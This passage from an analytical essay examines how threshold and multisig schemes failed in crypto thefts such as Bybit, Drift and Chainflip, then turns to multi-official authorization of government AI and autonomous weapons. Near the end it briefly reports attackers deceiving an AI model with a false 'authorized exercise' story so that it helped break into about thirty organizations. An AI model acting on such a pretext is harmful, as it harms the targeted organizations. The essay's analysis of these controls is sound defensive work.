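Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, set out a procedure for answering both questions. All three work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu, and one of their test cases is a Havenlon protocol. For a threshold scheme, the procedure reduces to four steps.

1. Name the protected action. It should be an event, such as a bridge paying out a particular deposit, and not the approval that normally comes before it.
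2. List every route to that event. Besides the ordinary route, the list should include software updates, key replacement, recovery procedures, emergency overrides, maintenance access and any way to switch off a check.
3. For each route, write down the contributions it cannot do without and assign each one to its controller. A controller who supplies three of them still counts once.
4. Cross out any group of controllers that contains a smaller group able to cause the event. The size of the smallest group left is the effective threshold.

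Wu and colleagues give the example of a machine that signs documents. Normally one party sends the machine a command, and a second party, which can refuse, accepts it and signs. A third party maintains the machine and can install new firmware, then sign through a maintenance function. Either the first two parties together or the maintainer alone can therefore produce a signature, so the effective threshold is one. A diagram of the normal approval process would not include the maintainer.

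Havenlon's protocol has the same problem. The ordinary route needs five separate controllers, but Wu and colleagues found that replacing a certificate opens another route that needs only three. The finding is easier to believe because it is awkward for a company to publish about its own design. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have found every route in the products customers use.

The third step takes the most judgment. Wu and colleagues treat things as one controller if they share an administrator, an owner, a source of updates or anything else that would let one break-in reach them all. Two servers on different continents count as one controller if the same person can log in to both, while two parts of a single device can count as separate controllers if different parties manage their code and keys.

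A check on someone's power is independent of that person only if they cannot change its rule, supply all its inputs, switch it off or bypass it. The inputs are easy to overlook. A program whose rule nobody can alter still offers no protection against a person who controls all the information it relies on.

The method can only find routes that somebody thought to list. It also does not assess whether separate controllers might conspire or whether a single fault might affect them all.

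### Ronin and the root key

For Ronin, the protected action is the release of deposits on Ethereum. If the four validators that Sky Mavis did not identify belonged to four separate organizations, the money could be released either by Sky Mavis alone, using Axie DAO's signature, or by Axie DAO and the other four together. The effective threshold was therefore one organization. But Sky Mavis could not have blocked withdrawals by refusing to sign, because the other five validators were still a quorum.

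Changing the rule was another possible way around the threshold. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold and replaced validators. If it needed nobody else's consent to do this, it could also have lowered the threshold or filled the list with its own validators. The effective threshold would then have been one, even if nine independent organizations had held the keys.

Leaving rule changes aside, suppose that a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into each controller, independently of the others. With nine controllers holding one key each, the chance of getting at least five keys is

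Σ C(9, i) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 5 to 9, which is 0.0033%, or about once in 30,000.

If one controller holds five of the keys, a single break-in is enough, and the chance is 5%, about 1,500 times higher. The table applies the same assumption to Ronin and to the repairs it could have made.

| Arrangement | Effective threshold | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Mavis has four keys and the use of Axie DAO's signature | 1 | 5% |
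| Axie DAO's permission removed | 2 | 1.1% |
| Three company keys moved to new organizations, permission kept | 4 | 0.02% |
| Both changes | 5 | 0.0033% |

In the second row, the thief has to break into Sky Mavis and at least one of the five outsiders, so the chance is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or 1.1%. Removing the permission reduces the risk by less than a factor of five, while moving the three keys reduces it by a factor of about 250.

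The DNS root shows why it is important to name the action precisely. Verisign's key can be enough to get a resolver to accept a forged root record. Signing a false list with the root key ordinarily takes seven people (four staff and three crypto officers), but the four staff are enough if they drill the deposit boxes open. Since the group of seven includes those four, the last step removes it, leaving no outsiders.

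Someone trying to bribe or trick individual employees would have to succeed with four of them. But all four work for ICANN or its affiliate, so the effective threshold is one for someone who can give ICANN's management an order that the staff will follow. An audit that reports a threshold should therefore state which threat it applies to.

Wu and colleagues distinguish the power to act from control of the evidence, and ask whether a group that can act could also suppress any contrary record. ICANN's four employees would find suppressing the evidence harder than acting, because the officers would see the drilled boxes.

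### One person behind many servers

Multichain, a bridge connecting many blockchains, protected its deposits with keys split among several servers, which signed jointly. In July 2023 its team announced that Chinese police had taken away the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, on 21 May and had confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. The servers reportedly all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could access.

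This first locked the team out of the servers, so they could not maintain them, and some users' transfers got stuck. Then, on 6 and 7 July, somebody moved more than $125 million out of the bridge to addresses the team did not recognize. A week later, Multichain announced that it was closing down.

A threshold scheme can trade the risk of theft against the risk of loss only if separate parties control the key shares. If one party controls them all, a single theft or loss is enough to defeat the scheme. Multichain therefore had the inconvenience of a threshold scheme without protection against either risk, and splitting the key among more servers under the same account would not have helped.

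Multichain's users could not have told from the signatures that the keys were not independent. To find out, an auditor would have had to ask who rented each server and who could reset the password.

### Changing the rule instead of meeting it

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that its customers deposit to earn rewards. Its bridge used a messaging system from LayerZero Labs, in which each application chooses its own verifiers. A verifier watches one blockchain and signs a statement, for use on another, that a message was sent. According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), Kelp's bridge once required two verifiers to agree. The bridge's owner then changed the rule to require only one, which LayerZero Labs itself ran.

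On 18 April 2026 thieves took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from the bridge. Investigators attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. Six weeks earlier the thieves had tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into installing malware, and they later used the developer's login sessions to reach two servers that supplied the verifier with data. They altered the servers to report a message that nobody had sent. The servers still returned correct data to the company's monitoring tools, so the tools detected nothing.

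The verifier also used an outside source of information, but the hackers flooded that source with traffic until it stopped responding. About an hour later, the verifier relied on the two altered servers and signed the false message. The verifier could have prevented the theft if it had stopped signing when it lost the outside source, but then every ordinary outage would have caused a lockout. LayerZero Labs now requires several independent sources to agree before the verifier signs.

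The verifier had its own signing threshold. Several of its servers each had a key, and a quorum of them had to sign. LayerZero Labs found no evidence that anyone had stolen those keys. The signatures were genuine, but one company held all the keys and the servers relied on the same false information. A second verifier would have helped only if it had used a different source of information.

LayerZero Labs first blamed Kelp, saying it had chosen a single verifier against LayerZero's guidance. Kelp replied that this arrangement was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had privately approved it (yyctrader, *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*). Kelp also cited an analysis in which 47% of about 2,665 active applications relied on one verifier. LayerZero Labs later conceded that it had made a mistake by acting as the only verifier for such valuable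 transactions (The Block, *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*).

Returning to two verifiers would not by itself have made the bridge safe, because an ordinary account with a single key could change the bridge's settings. A thief with that key could presumably have replaced both verifiers with one they controlled. The effective threshold was therefore probably one even under the 2-of-2 rule, though the thieves in April used a different method. LayerZero Labs now advises applications to put control of their settings under a multisig with independent signers. It also advises them to choose their settings explicitly, because any change LayerZero Labs makes to the defaults affects applications that rely on them.

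In general, an attacker can either meet a scheme's threshold or change its rules, so the scheme is only as strong as the easier of the two. If payments need five of nine keys but two of three administrators can replace the list of keys, the effective threshold is two. Organizations still need some way to change the rules, as the owners of the frozen Parity wallets discovered, but a change should need approval from at least as many independent controllers as the action itself.

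LayerZero Labs also stopped signing for applications that require no other verifier. An owner who weakens the rule to 1-of-1 therefore loses LayerZero's signature, but can still appoint a less demanding company as the sole verifier.

LayerZero Labs also plans a default of at least 3-of-3. A failure at any one verifier would then stop all messages, but this may still be a good tradeoff for a bridge, because messages can wait until the verifier is working again, whereas stolen money is rarely recovered.

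A quorum can also approve a way to bypass itself. Safe, a widely used multisig program on Ethereum, lets owners add a module, a separate program that can make payments from the wallet without their signatures. Modules are useful for regular payments and for recovery. Because only adding a module requires a quorum, a 4-of-7 wallet with a module controlled by a single account has an effective threshold of one. Axie DAO's forgotten permission at Ronin worked similarly. A module that can pay only small amounts, or only certain recipients, does less damage if an attacker gains control of it.

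### One flaw in every key holder's software

THORChain and Chainflip exchange coins between blockchains and keep them in vaults that groups of validators control with threshold signatures. In 2026 thieves emptied vaults at both services by exploiting flaws in software the validators shared, without bribing or deceiving any validator.

Anyone who puts up a large enough deposit can become a THORChain validator. On 13 May a new validator joined, and the network randomly assigned it to one of its five vaults. Two days later the validator took about $10.7 million from that vault (THORChain).

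The validators signed with a library, originally from the cryptocurrency company Binance, that had three weaknesses. None looked serious alone, but together they let one participant learn the others' key shares a little at a time during signing sessions. After 864 failed sessions over two and a half days, the newcomer had the vault's whole key and could sign alone, so the effective threshold was one. A higher nominal threshold would at most have made the thief collect more shares.

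Binance had fixed two of the weaknesses in 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain had reviewed them and decided that none justified an emergency update. It was planning to replace the whole signing method, and in November 2025 it hired a specialist company to build the new one by the first half of 2026. Blockworks stresses that fixes for this type of attack had existed for nearly three years, while THORChain stresses that nobody had described the combination. Both claims can be true, but the updates would have protected THORChain whether or not it knew about the combination.

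The explanation comes mainly from THORChain itself. Its team needed two cryptographers and advanced AI models to produce a working demonstration, even though the team knew where to look. An independent researcher, Banteg, reproduced part of the attack but emphasized that this did not prove the attack would work efficiently against a live group of validators.

The failed sessions were the best warning. Sessions often fail for innocent reasons, and the network fined the newcomer a small amount each time. But nobody was counting failures by validator, so nobody saw that the newcomer was causing far more than its share. THORChain is now adding such a count.

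THORChain also had two automatic checks on its vault balances. In the first, each validator refuses to sign a payment that would leave a vault short. This check never ran on the thief's payments because the thief signed them without the group. The second check compares the money in each vault with the amount that should be there. It detected the loss within minutes and began to halt trading, but the money was already gone.

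Two features of the design limited the damage. To reach another vault, the thief would have needed another validator in that vault's group and another large deposit. Coins on blockchains such as Solana were safe because THORChain had to use a different signature method for them, one the flaws did not affect.

White reports that any 100 of Chainflip's 150 validators could sign together, and that the network replaced its key every three days. If a thief had a 5% chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the chance of stealing 100 would be less than one in 10⁹⁰. Nevertheless, on 21 November 2026 a thief signed with Chainflip's keys and took about $12.6 million, almost everything in its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

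Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says the thief registered as a validator the day before the theft with the minimum deposit. The account never joined the group that signs, but the existing validators accepted network connections from it, as they did from any candidate. The thief apparently used a flaw in a third-party networking library to run programs on the validators' machines and copy their key shares. Chainflip has not yet confirmed every step.

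THORChain's flaws were in the signing software and Chainflip's was in ordinary networking code, but in both cases the thief copied the keys and signed outside the network. The 100-of-150 rule relied on every additional share being about as hard to get as the first. But a method that worked on one machine could also work on all the others that ran the library.

THORChain re-forms its groups and replaces their keys about every three days, slightly longer than its thief needed. Replacing the keys daily might have interrupted that theft, but could not have been relied on to stop the one at Chainflip, where validators had been accepting connections from the thief for less than 20 hours when the first payment left.

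An automatic monitor at Chainflip detected the first theft after eight minutes, at 06:49 UTC. The monitor was still being tested and had given false alarms, so its warning went to an internal channel and woke nobody. The thief emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after that warning. A person raised the alarm at 07:41, the first responder was online at 07:52, and new keys were in use at 08:22. Even if someone had begun the same half-hour response at the first warning, it would have finished too late to save the Ethereum vault.

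On Bitcoin, replacing a stolen key does not protect the money until the owner moves it to an address that the new key controls. Onchain Diary's *A 20,500 FLIP Validator Took Chainflip's Vault Keys* (2026) reports that the thief took the last 10.48 bitcoin at 11:24, three hours after Chainflip had changed its keys. Those coins were still at an address that the old key controlled, so moving them sooner could have saved them.

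### Different software for different key holders

One remedy is for key holders to use different programs, so that a flaw in one does not expose a quorum. To show how the number of programs affects the risk, the table divides Chainflip's 150 keys equally among one, two or three programs. It assumes that each year, each program has a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes all its keys and a separate 2% chance of a fault that stops them all from signing.

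| Programs | Keys on each | Keys exposed by one flaw | Keys left after one fault | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With two programs, neither has the 100 keys needed for a signature, so the network works like a 2-of-2 wallet. A thief needs a flaw in both programs, but a fault in either one stops the network from signing. With three programs, any two have exactly 100 keys between them, so the network works like a 2-of-3 wallet, which reduces both dangers.

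These figures assume that the programs fail independently, but separately named programs may share code or repeat the same mistake. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a flaw common to all three, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%, which is still less than a third of the risk with one program. Inherited code is a real danger. After its own theft, THORChain delayed publishing the technical details until it could warn other projects that used the same cryptography.

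Using different programs also adds faults. With three programs, the chance that at least one has a flaw that exposes its keys rises from 2% to 5.9%, although one such flaw is no longer enough for a theft. Programs can also disagree about what is valid. In November 2025, a malformed transaction on the Cardano blockchain triggered a bug in a software library that split the network's computers into two groups following different versions of the ledger, according to Intersect's *Incident report* (2025). A similar disagreement can prevent a threshold scheme from signing if too few key holders agree on what to sign.

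The biggest drawback of using several signing libraries is maintenance. THORChain had trouble keeping even one up to date, partly because changes to cryptographic code take so much work. With three, it would have had to review and repair each one, and three neglected libraries could easily be worse than one that is well maintained. Threshold signatures make using different libraries harder still, because the programs exchange several rounds of messages and must implement every detail of the protocol the same way. Multisig makes it easier, because each key holder only has to produce an ordinary signature on the same message.

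LayerZero Labs and THORChain are considering versions of the two-program arrangement. LayerZero Labs is writing a second program for its verifier and will require both programs to approve each message. THORChain is exploring vaults with two keys, each protected by a different kind of cryptography. Either design would make theft harder and lockout more likely. LayerZero's two programs would have the same owner, so they would protect against a bug in one but not against an intruder who can control both.

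A group could instead try to prove that its one program has no flaws. Narula (2026), writing about a theft from Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, points out that a proof covering only the cryptography would have missed the cause, which was a bug in a cache (a temporary store of earlier results). Chainflip's flaw was also outside the cryptography. Proving that a whole system is correct, including its databases and network connections, is much harder, but Narula still sees great value in checking individual components.

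The key shares can also be kept in separate devices that never release them. A thief who broke into Chainflip's machines could not then have copied the shares, but might still have been able to request signatures, much as the intruder at Ronin did with Axie DAO's key. The devices would need their own limits on what they sign.

A small multisig group can get much of the benefit cheaply by buying different makes of signing device. For a 2-of-3 wallet, three makes are enough to prevent a flaw in one from exposing a quorum, and nobody has to write new software. The same policy would be less useful for the DNS root, because every HSM holds the complete root key. With a second make, ICANN might not have had to abandon the key it generated in 2023, but a thief could then have stolen the key through an extraction flaw in either make.

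## Signers who approved what they could not check

The thieves at Chainflip copied the validators' key shares and produced the signatures themselves. At the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 and the trading platform Drift in April 2026, thieves got the key holders to sign instead of stealing their keys. The signatures were genuine and the programs counted them correctly, but the signers apparently thought they were approving something else.

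### The display and the data

A private key signs a long string of digits that few people can read. A program translates the string into something like "send 100 ether to the everyday wallet", and the signer approves the translation. The signature covers only the string, so if the program shows one request and passes another to the key, the signer produces a valid signature on a request they never saw.

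Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, describes blind signing as authorizing a transaction without seeing its full details. People do this for convenience or because their equipment cannot show the details. The alternative is clear signing, in which the signer can verify the details before approving.

Requiring more signatures helps if the request looks suspicious enough that each signer might notice. Suppose each signer has a 30% chance of spotting the problem, independently of the others. Three signers will all miss it 34% of the time, and five will all miss it 17% of the time. But if the screen shows an ordinary request, there is nothing to spot, and all the signers will miss the problem no matter how many there are.

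Only a signer who checks the transaction against another source can catch the deception. If each signer independently checks 10% of the time, three signers will all miss it 73% of the time, and it would take 22 signers to bring the chance of a miss below 10%. One signer who checked 90% of the time would do about as well as all 22.

These figures assume that a signer who finds a problem warns the others. If those signers instead decline without warning anyone, a thief who needs three of five signatures can ask the remaining holders, and will get all three 99% of the time.

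### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet run by Safe, the multisig program for Ethereum. The wallet needed at least three signatures, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers reviewed each request on Safe's website before approving it on their own devices.

The thieves attacked the website. According to Safe's account in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they compromised a Safe developer's laptop and took over the developer's Amazon cloud login sessions, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication. The security firm Sygnia found the altered code in Safe's cloud storage. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes the code as highly targeted, and the site worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

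On 21 February 2025 Bybit's signers began a routine transfer. When a signer approved it, the altered code saved a copy of the original request and sent a different one to the signer's device. After the device signed, the code restored the original request and attached the new signature. The next signer therefore also started from the original request, and the code could repeat the switch.

| | What Safe's website showed | What the keys signed |
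|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another of Bybit's own wallets | A program written by the thieves |
| Amount of ether | The planned transfer | Zero |
| Operation | An ordinary payment | Run the thieves' program with the wallet's own powers |
| Attached instruction | Normally none | An apparent transfer of zero tokens |

A Safe wallet, like the Parity wallets, is a short program that takes its rules from a second program, whose address it stores in a fixed place in its memory. The apparent token transfer replaced that address with one the thieves had chosen, so the wallet began to follow their rules. They then emptied it without any more signatures.

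Rivas and colleagues put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts it at about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korean activity it calls TraderTraitor. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the altered code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft.

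A withdrawal cap like Ronin's would not have stopped the request that gave the thieves control of Bybit's wallet, because that request moved no money. If the cap had been part of the wallet's rules, the thieves would have replaced it along with the other rules. The wallet nominally required at least three signatures, but anyone who could alter Safe's website could obtain them all, so the effective threshold was one.

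In a post quoted by the forum user fresh_geezer, Bybit's chief executive wrote that all the signers saw the correct address on a genuine Safe page. Rivas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the code, though they did not see the signers' screens.

The signers had a better chance of catching the switch on their own devices. Some hardware wallets can display each field of a Safe request, including the destination and a digit for the operation. The digit is 0 for an ordinary payment, and it was 1 in the thieves' request. But Bybit had also approved a request with a 1 for a legitimate token transfer on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the digit could easily have mistaken the thieves' request for another such transfer. Other devices cannot display the fields, so their owners have to sign blindly.

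### Drift, April 2026

Drift, which has since renamed itself Velocity DEX, runs an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council held the keys to its administrative powers, and any two members could use them. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that the council had no timelock, so an action could take effect as soon as the second member approved it.

A Solana transaction must normally include a recent marker from the ledger, and it expires 60 to 90 seconds after the marker was issued. A feature called a durable nonce replaces the marker with a number stored in a special account. The signed transaction then stays valid until the number changes, and only the account's designated authority can change it. Legitimate uses include offline signing, scheduled payments and complicated group approvals (BlockEden.xyz, 2026).

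The thieves had prepared for months. From autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, according to Drift (2026). They deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange and shared links to software they claimed to be developing. One contributor's device may have been infected when they copied the group's code, and another contributor installed what the group said was a wallet app. Drift called these findings preliminary.

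By 23 March 2026 at least two council members had signed transactions that used durable nonces. Four days later Drift moved the council to a new wallet because it was replacing one member. This made the earlier signatures useless, though there is no sign that Drift knew about them. By 30 March the thieves again had the approvals they needed. BlockSec suggests that the move helped the thieves, because members expect unusual administrative requests during such a change.

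On 1 April Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, at roughly 16:05 UTC, the thieves submitted two transactions. The first proposed a new administrator and recorded one approval. The second recorded another approval and carried out the change.

The thieves now controlled the exchange's settings. They listed a nearly worthless token they had created, made the exchange value their holding at hundreds of millions of dollars, and raised the withdrawal limits too high to restrict them. They then borrowed real assets against the token, making 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. Four Pillars (2026), a research firm, reports that Drift first told users to stop depositing around 18:10, two hours after the takeover.

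Some of this account comes from Drift and some from outside analysts. One of those analysts, Choudhury (*Inside the Drift Exploit*, 2026), works for a company that sells multisig security tools.

| Question | What Drift has stated | What analysts add or infer |
|---|---|---|
| How did the thieves get in? | The false trading firm was the likely route | It probably gave them access to the signers' devices or routines (Choudhury) |
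| How did they get the approvals? | Through "transaction misrepresentation" | Signers probably took the requests for routine administration (Four Pillars) |
| Why was there no delay? | Drift will introduce timelocks | The move on 27 March removed an earlier delay, typically 24 to 72 hours (Choudhury) |
| How much did they take? | $295.4 million | $285.3 million, counted from one of the thieves' accounts (BlockSec) |

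Drift's figure comes from the recovery plan it published about a month after the theft. In June Drift announced that the security firm Mandiant had conclusively attributed the theft to UNC6862, a North Korean group. Drift's early account had attributed it, with less confidence, to a different North Korean group.

It is still unclear whether malware showed the council members a false request, as at Bybit, or whether the thieves gave them a false explanation for a real one. A trustworthy screen would show members the real request despite the malware, but it would not help a member who read that the request changed the administrator and believed this was part of the planned move.

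### Whether signers check

The public evidence is discouraging but limited. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers trusted the website and did not carefully check what they were signing. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM likewise said that the signers approved the request without verifying the full details on the hardware device. At Drift, the thieves needed two sets of approvals within about a week and got both.

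None of these accounts measures how often signers check or how often they refuse a false request. Thefts that a careful signer prevents rarely make the news, so the known cases probably make signers look more careless than they are. Even so, Rivas and colleagues advise designers to assume that blind signing is "highly likely to occur". The thefts at Bybit and Drift support that advice, so a wallet should not depend on every signer reading closely every time.

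### Verifying the meaning of a request

Each signer should be able to find out what an authorization will do without relying on the person or program that presents it. One way is to decode the data with a second program that someone else wrote and hosts. Choudhury recommends simulating each transaction before signing and viewing the proposal through a separate interface.

The second program must examine the data that the key is about to sign. At Bybit, the altered code restored the original request before saving it to Safe's server, so a signer who looked up the stored request in a different program would probably have seen the original. A better check would have been to enter the intended transfer on another computer, calculate its hash, and compare it with the hash on the signing device, which would have been different. Safe's server now rejects a request if the attached signature does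 not match it.

This sort of check takes minutes for a simple payment and much longer for a complicated change, which a specialist may need to interpret. An exchange that pays thousands of customers a day could not do it for every withdrawal, but it could for transfers from a cold wallet. Drift's relaunch rules require signers to verify every transaction outside the main signing interface before they approve it.

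A separate display protects against an infected computer. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, says its screen gets its information from a secure chip, not the computer's operating system. Drift will also require signers to use devices reserved for signing. The extra equipment is cheap compared with what it protects, but each signer must keep it at hand and read long strings of characters on a small screen.

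Even a screen that shows a request accurately may be hard to understand. Rivas and colleagues point out that EIP-712, the standard behind these displays, shows the fields of a request but cannot translate an instruction nested inside one of them. The device may correctly display the digits of an instruction that will replace a wallet's rules without showing the signer what the instruction does.

Rivas and colleagues therefore suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only send ether and tokens. Every request would then have fit in a plain sentence, and the instruction that replaced the rules would have been impossible. Checking would have been faster, but Bybit would have had to build and test a new wallet whenever it needed a new function.

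They also suggest an automatic service that compares each request with a written policy, such as a list of permitted destinations. The service has to act before the signatures leave the signers' devices, or be part of the wallet, because anyone can submit a Safe transaction once it has enough signatures. At Bybit the thieves submitted the transaction themselves, so a check that Bybit ran just before its own submissions would have missed it.

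### Expiry and withdrawal

An authorization also needs an end date or a practical way to cancel it. Without either, someone can use it in circumstances the signer did not foresee. At Drift, the durable nonces let the thieves collect approvals one at a time, keep them hidden and choose when to use them. Under Solana's ordinary time limit, they would have had to submit each approval almost immediately, so the first would have appeared on the public ledger while they were still looking for the second.

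Expiry would not have helped Bybit, because the thieves used the signatures as soon as they had enough.

An expiry date on an approval protects against deception better than a right to withdraw it. A deceived signer does not know there is anything to withdraw, and on Solana may not have the authority to change the stored number. Drift accidentally cancelled the first set of approvals when it moved to a new wallet, but the thieves replaced them within three days.

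A short validity period can slow a group down. Suppose three of five holders must sign the same message within 90 seconds, and each holder is at their desk a third of the time, independently of the others. At least three holders are at their desks only 21% of the time.

A program can avoid most of this delay by recording each approval publicly as it arrives, so that each signature can expire within minutes while the proposal stays open for days. Squads, the multisig program Drift used, works this way. Drift has decided to disable durable nonces for all its signers, which will make offline signing harder but should not force members to sign at the same moment.

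The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 shows how thieves can get around even a very short limit. It cost the exchange about $6.3 billion, more than four times the loss at Bybit. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports no evidence that any private key leaked. The exchange's automatic systems signed withdrawals the thieves had written, without human review.

Since May 2025, an ordinary Ethereum wallet has been able to sign an instruction that gives a program control of it. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the instruction works only if it carries the number of the wallet's next transaction. Binance's busiest wallet used up a number every few seconds, so a signed instruction soon became invalid.

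The thieves had Binance's system sign fifty copies of an instruction, numbered consecutively. A human signer might have questioned the repetition. Forty-nine of the copies failed and one worked. About three and a half minutes later, the thieves took $2.53 billion in a single transaction.

The instruction that worked had no end date and stayed in force until the same key signed a cancellation. The thieves later used it to take another $823 million. An expiry date on a signature is therefore not enough if the signature grants a lasting power. The power needs an end date too, and so did Axie DAO's permission at Ronin.

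### Timelocks

Four Pillars recommends a timelock of at least 48 hours on changes to an exchange's most important settings, including its administrator.

With such a delay, the second transaction at Drift could have recorded an approval but could not have replaced the administrator. The proposal would have been on the public ledger for two days while the money was still safe. Drift took about two hours to respond once the theft had begun, so two days would probably have been enough if anybody had been watching the ledger. Drift's new rules combine timelocks with automatic alerts.

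A delay on changes to the wallet's code could also have saved Bybit. The signers would have had time to notice that the expected transfer had not arrived and that an unfamiliar change was pending. But someone would have had to read the pending change somewhere other than Safe's website, where the thieves could have hidden it.

Someone must also be able to cancel a waiting action. If any holder can cancel alone, one hostile holder can block every action and cause a lockout. If cancelling takes a quorum, enough holders must learn of the problem and respond before the delay ends. Drift's council could have required two members to cancel, the same number as to approve, and the three members who had not been deceived would have been enough.

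The delay applies to honest actions too. If an exchange discovers a flaw in its code, a 48-hour timelock also delays the fix. A group can reduce this problem by letting an emergency pause take effect immediately and delaying everything else. A mistaken pause inconveniences customers, but the group can reverse it, whereas it can rarely reverse a mistaken payment.

### How the root ceremony compares

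Participants in a root key ceremony follow a published script and check the request against information from outside the room. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the request's fingerprint for everyone to compare with the one on the screen.

Because the 64-character fingerprint would be tedious to read aloud and easy to mishear, the signing program turns it into 32 distinctive words. According to CircleID, the list for the last quarter of 2022 began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". Bybit's procedure had no comparable step. If each signer had received the fingerprint of the intended transfer by phone and compared it with the one on the device, the switch would have been obvious.

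The program also shows when each signature takes effect and expires and which keys it covers. The first list for that quarter was valid from 1 to 22 October. Unlike the approvals at Drift, each list is valid only for a fixed period and only for the keys on it, so a thief who obtained one early could not use it to appoint a new administrator or authenticate any other key.

The ceremony still has a weak point similar to Bybit's. One laptop displays the words and dates and also sends the data to the HSM. If someone altered the laptop's software, it could show the correct words while the HSM signed something else. ICANN's published operating system and logs make this harder to hide. Verisign also checks the signed lists before using them, which should expose a wrong list but would not reveal an extra one someone secretly kept.

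A ceremony takes hours, which ICANN can afford because it signs so seldom.

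## Requiring several officials to authorize government AI

Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, carry it out slowly or report it. In South Korea in 2024, for example, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy. Forethought fears that governments will lose this protection as AI systems take over the work of soldiers and civil servants.

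Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the argument at greater length. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so a plotter would not need to control every military machine. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing. He also thought that US law might already allow the military to program robots to follow only the president's instructions.

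The US military has reportedly used the AI model Claude in its raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for help with targeting in Iran, according to Forethought. The military is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo recently set deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the proposals specify

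Forethought's 2025 report describes two ways to keep one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. The first keeps the existing hierarchy and gives each lower-level officer a small group of machines, so a general has to go through human subordinates. The second lets a large group of machines act together but requires several high-ranking officials to approve the orders it receives.

Dividing command among many officers carries different risks from requiring several officials to approve every order. Suppose that 100 officers each command ten armed drones. A general who wants 10% of the drones for a coup has to persuade ten officers, but any officer can misuse ten drones alone. If five of seven officials must approve every order instead, nobody can misuse even one drone alone, but any five officials can use all 1,000. One absent officer grounds ten drones under the first arrangement,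 while three absent officials ground the whole fleet under the second.

Forethought would require more approvers for larger changes to strategic objectives and might let a court veto unlawful orders. It does not say how many officials should approve, which offices they should hold, whether they should use keys, or where a machine should check their approval. The 2026 post mentions "multi-party authorization schemes" once, in a list of possible rules for autonomous weapons that also includes geofencing and a limit on the force one person can command.

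In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, independent researcher Burak Oktenli considered where the check should be placed. Pentagon policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but Oktenli argues that nothing in the machines guarantees that anyone exercises that judgment before the machines act. Safeguards inside an AI model are not enough, because an attacker may get around them with a false story. In 2025, attackers linked to a state told a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise and used it to do most of the work of breaking into about thirty organizations.

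Oktenli therefore wants a separate mechanism to check permission at the point of action, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI system does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would pause for a fixed time and abort if no authorization arrived. It could still collect sensor data or change position without authorization. This would protect a commander against a machine that acts too quickly or that an enemy has deceived, but it would not protect anyone against the commander, because the mechanism requires only the commander's authorization.

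*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) includes a signature rule, but it covers only who may restart an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) after the agent has halted because its behavior stayed too far from an approved baseline. The software first records the time and cause of the halt, a unique number and a hash of the agent's recent actions. People on a registered list then sign that record along with a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate. In the k-of-n version, which is the same as an m-of-n threshold, the decision counts only if at least k different people have signed the same text.

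Fernandez tested the threshold version on 7,000 simulated events with up to three signers. In 2,000 of them, someone with one key tried to satisfy a two-signature rule by forging the second signature or counting the first one twice, and the program rejected every attempt. In another test, the program received the same signed record 1,000 times. It accepted only the first copy when it checked the unique number and all 1,000 when it did not.

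The tests show that the program counts signatures correctly, as Ronin's did in March 2022. Fernandez's design does not cover stolen keys, and Fernandez describes it as a way to establish accountability, not to control access. A signer can still approve something malicious, and the record will then prove which key approved it.

The agent cannot change the list of signers, because each change needs its own signed decision. But the basic design requires only one signature, and a higher threshold is optional. An operator who required two signatures for a restart but only one to change the list would allow a single signer to replace the list.

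### Existing government rules

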